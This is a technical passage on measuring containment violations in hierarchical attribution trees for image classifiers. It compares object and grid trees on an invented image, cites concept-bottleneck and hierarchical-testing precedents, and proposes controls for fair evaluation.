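The finished heatmap shows neither containment violations nor discarded regions. Most published evaluations score only this heatmap, so they can't detect the violations.

A heatmap has one value per pixel, and a region's total is the sum over its pixels, so the totals of two children always add up to their parent's total, whichever tree produced the map. Containment depends on the classifier's masked score for each region, which the map doesn't include. Pointing scores and overlap with an object mask compare the map with the object's outline, so they would give the same result for an identical map made without a tree.

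Insertion and deletion curves come closer to testing consistency, because they run the classifier on nested sets of pixels. If the segments of the invented image appear in the order face, body, grass, cat, the scores are 0.8, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.7. The drop from 1.1 to 0.7 is a real reversal, but the insertion score hides it by averaging the curve. A curve that goes 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 1.0 has the same average as one that goes 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, although only the first falls. The nested sets also follow the pixel ranking, so most of them are not regions of the tree.

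Zhou and colleagues report no violation rate for any of the trees they compare, although counting violations in O-Shap's tree would have taken almost no extra computation. The merging step already needs the masked score of every segment at every level, so the count would require only a threshold and the score of the whole image in addition.

### Direct measures

Four measures compare parents with children directly. In the first, a(T) is the attribution of a parent T, and the sum runs over its children:

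- **Attribution gap:** a(T) − Σ a(child).
- **Containment violation rate:** the number of positive children with a negative parent, divided by the number of positive children.
- **Converse failure rate:** the number of positive parents without a positive child, divided by the number of positive parents.
- **Conflicting part:** the part of T's summed Shapley values that comes from interactions involving some but not all of its segments.

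Zheng and colleagues introduced both the conflicting part and the difference between a region's Shapley value when it is treated as a single unit and the sum of its segments' Shapley values. The two rates follow directly from the definitions of containment and its converse.

The table shows the measures for both trees of the invented image, with a threshold of 0.5. Gaps and conflicting parts are summed as absolute values over each tree's parents. Two rows leave out the whole image, which is the same in both trees.

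| Measure | Object tree | Grid tree |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution gap, Owen values | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution gap, Shapley values of regrouped segments (without whole image) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Attribution gap, masked scores | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Containment violation rate | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Converse failure rate | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Conflicting part (without whole image) | 0.3 | 0.5 |

No version of the attribution gap shows that the grid tree joins a dog's face to a cat. With masked scores, the grid tree even has the smaller gap, because it separates the dog's face from its body and so hides most of their overlap. Choosing the tree with the smallest gap would therefore give the wrong tree here.

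The conflicting part favours the object tree, but the difference is narrowed because interactions of opposite sign partly cancel in the region with the face and the cat. If each interaction is counted at its absolute value, as in Zheng and colleagues' measure Q, that region's conflict rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and the totals become 0.5 for the object tree and 1.3 for the grid tree. However, the number of combinations limits Q to a handful of segments.

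Attribution gaps also depend on the scale of the classifier's output. Zheng and colleagues use the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. Suppose p is 1% for a fully masked image, 10% when either of two regions is visible and 55% when both are. In log-odds, the two regions contribute independently, and the gap between the parent's masked score and the sum of its children's is exactly zero. In probabilities, the gap is +0.36. The two rates don't depend on the scale, because converting the threshold along with the scores leaves every yes-or-no decision unchanged.

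### A precedent from concept labels

Researchers have already measured a rate of this kind for labels. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, study classifiers that first decide which named concepts apply to an image, such as "school" or "building", and then predict the class from those concepts. If "school" is active, "building" should be too. Their measure is

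consistency = 1 − (active children with an inactive parent) / (active children),

which is one minus the containment violation rate, with concepts in place of regions. They take the parent-child pairs from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

A model could score 100% on this measure by activating every concept, because no parent would be inactive. To prevent this, Uyterlinde and colleagues set the cut-off for each competing method so that it activates the same number of concepts on average as their own method, HypCBM. HypCBM activates a concept when the image falls inside a cone that represents the concept in a curved space, and a strictness setting η controls how many concepts become active.

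The next table gives the consistency for 1,503 concept pairs on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs. Lower values of η are stricter. The first two methods use the same underlying network, and the third uses a network that had hierarchy-aware training on 20 times as much data.

| η | Standard activation | HypCBM | Hierarchy-aware network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 1.4 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
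| 1.3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The first two columns differ only in the activation rule, and region trees lack this kind of comparison. HypCBM is clearly the more consistent of the two at every setting. Whether it is more consistent than the third method depends on the setting, so reporting only η = 1.4 would lead to the opposite conclusion from reporting only η = 1.2.

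Uyterlinde and colleagues describe HypCBM's activations as hierarchically consistent by construction, but at the strictest setting, 83% of the active child concepts had an inactive parent. The construction would guarantee consistency only if every child's cone, after scaling by η, lay inside its parent's, which training encourages but does not enforce. O-Shap's claim to satisfy containment also relies on its construction, so it should likewise be checked by counting violations.

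The same guard applies to region trees. The violation rate is zero if the threshold is low enough to make every region positive, and undefined if it is so high that no region is positive. A fair comparison therefore needs trees with similar shares of positive regions. At a threshold of 0.5, both trees of the invented image happen to have four positive regions out of seven.

Even then, some agreement between parents and children is due to chance. If a child's decision did not depend on its parent's, the expected consistency would equal the share of parent-child links with a positive parent. That share is four out of six, or 67%, in both trees. The grid tree's consistency is also 67%, no better than chance, while the object tree's is 100%.

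### Hierarchical hypothesis testing

Statisticians have a procedure whose results always satisfy containment. It is used to find, for example, which of many thousands of genetic variants are related to a disease. Neighbouring variants are often so strongly correlated that the data can't distinguish them, so the procedure tests groups of variants arranged in a tree. The null hypothesis for a group is that none of its members has an effect.

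The procedure first tests the group of all variables. Whenever a group is significant, it tests that group's children, and it tests nothing below a group that isn't significant. A child can therefore be significant only if its parent is. *A sequential rejection testing method for high-dimensional regression with correlated variables* (2015) writes this rule as a correction factor that is infinite unless all the groups above were significant. *Group Inference in High Dimensions with Applications to Hierarchical Testing* (2019) points out that stopping below non-significant groups also saves computation.

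Meinshausen proved in 2008 that the procedure limits the probability of any false discovery in the tree to a chosen level α. *Hierarchical inference for genome-wide association studies* (2018) explains that the correction is mild near the top, because in a balanced tree each p-value is corrected only for the number of groups at its level. With 64 leaves and α = 0.05, the whole set must have a p-value of at most 0.05, each of its two children 0.025, and a single leaf about 0.0008.

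The converse requirement, that a significant cluster must have a significant member, can fail by design. According to *Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables* (2013), highly correlated variables should end up in one small cluster, because the cluster is then relatively easy to recognise as relevant. If the cluster is significant but none of its members is, the data show that something in it matters but not which member. A hierarchical explanation could likewise stop at the smallest region for which there is good evidence.

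This procedure never tests the children of a non-significant group, so its violation rate is zero regardless of the data. Measuring containment with p-values would require testing every region separately and comparing the uncorrected results.

For genetic variants, the stopping rule has a sound basis. If a child group contains an effective variant, its parent does too, so a false null hypothesis for the child makes the parent's false as well. Sharma and colleagues used the same "contains at least one" logic for their region labels. Whether it holds for image regions depends on the hypothesis being tested.

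*SHAP-XRT* (2022) provides such a test for a single image. It compares the distribution of the classifier's output when a set of features is visible with the distribution when one more feature is visible. The hidden features take random values from the data distribution, conditional on the visible ones. The test gives a p-value for the null hypothesis that the two distributions are identical. The Shapley value instead averages differences between the mean outputs. If revealing a region raised the score by 0.4 for half of the random fillings and lowered it by 0.4 for the other half, the means would be equal, but the distributions could differ clearly.

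Unlike a fixed threshold, a test of this kind provides a way to judge whether a difference exceeds the variation between fillings. However, it needs a good model of what the hidden part of an image could contain, which is much harder to obtain than a grey patch. Rejecting the null hypothesis also shows only that a region affects the output, not that the region is positive for the class.

The null hypotheses in *SHAP-XRT* don't have the nesting that makes the stopping rule safe for genetic variants. If the cat lowered the score by 0.8 instead of 0.4, revealing the face and the cat together in an empty image would leave the score unchanged, although revealing either alone would change it. A hierarchical procedure that tested the grid tree's regions one at a time against an empty image would stop at this pair and never test the face. It would still limit false discoveries, but it would miss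 the face's real effect for the same reason the coarse-to-fine searches do.

### Controls for a fair test

Testing more thresholds requires no more runs of the classifier, because the masked scores stay the same. The table shows how much the containment violation rate in the invented image depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Object tree | Grid tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
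| 0.75 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.9 | no positive region | no positive region |

A parent-child pair violates containment at exactly the thresholds above the parent's score and no higher than the child's. Adding up the lengths of these ranges gives a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold. For thresholds above zero, the total is 0.1 for the object tree and 0.5 for the grid tree. If negative thresholds are included, both totals are 0.5, because the cat lowers the score of the region it shares with the grass to below the grass's own score. Researchers should therefore choose the range of thresholds before looking at the results.

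A study should repeat every measurement with several filler values and report how many violations persist, as well as the violation rate at each level of the tree. In a balanced binary tree with 64 leaves, 64 of the 126 parent-child links join a leaf to its parent, so a single overall rate mainly describes the smallest regions, where filler distorts scores most. Changing the filler also changes the score of the fully masked image. If a study subtracts that score as a baseline, it has to adjust the threshold for each filler, because the same threshold would otherwise represent a different decision.

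A tree with more levels has more places where containment can fail. If each step independently had a 5% chance of a reversal, 19% of 4-step paths would contain at least one, compared with 56% of 16-step paths. O-Shap's trees usually have 4 or 5 levels, while halving a 224×224 image down to single pixels takes 16 successive cuts. The equal budgets in Rashid and colleagues' experiments don't equalize depth, because their method splits some branches much further than others.

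Random trees show what violation rate to expect from a hierarchy that ignores the image's content. For the invented image, at a threshold of 0.5, the grid tree's rate of 33% is worse than the 22% average for the three trees with two levels, which include the grid tree itself. The average over all 15 binary trees is 38%, but the other 12 add the segments one at a time and are deeper than the grid tree. With real images, a program could generate the baseline by merging neighbouring segments at random until it obtained a tree of the required depth.

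**A model with known regions.** Rashid and colleagues' linear ideal model, whose score is the visible share of the object, has no containment violations and no gaps between a parent's masked score and the sum of its children's, so a program that reports either has a bug. The converse, that a positive parent has a positive child, can still fail. If a tree cuts the object in half, the parent scores 1 and each child scores 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.6 only the parent is positive. A converse failure therefore doesn't prove that the parts interact.

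A program that always reported zero violations would pass this check too, so a study also needs a model with known violations. One simple option is to subtract a penalty for a second object D:

v(S) = |S∩G|/|G| − c·|S∩D|/|D|,

where G is the first object and c sets the size of the penalty. The two masks then determine every violation in any tree, and the program's count should match. Neither model responds to filler, so they can check the counting but not the masking.

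Trees built from the same 64 segments share their leaves and root, which take 65 classifier runs, and each tree adds at most 62 more. Testing one tree against 20 random trees with 5 fillers therefore takes at most 5 × (65 + 21 × 62) = 6,835 runs per image, about as many as two and a half complete Owen calculations for 64 regions. Regions in the same image overlap and tend to succeed or fail together, so the uncertainty of the rate depends mainly on the number of images. Researchers should calculate it by resampling whole images instead of treating each parent-child pair as an independent observation.
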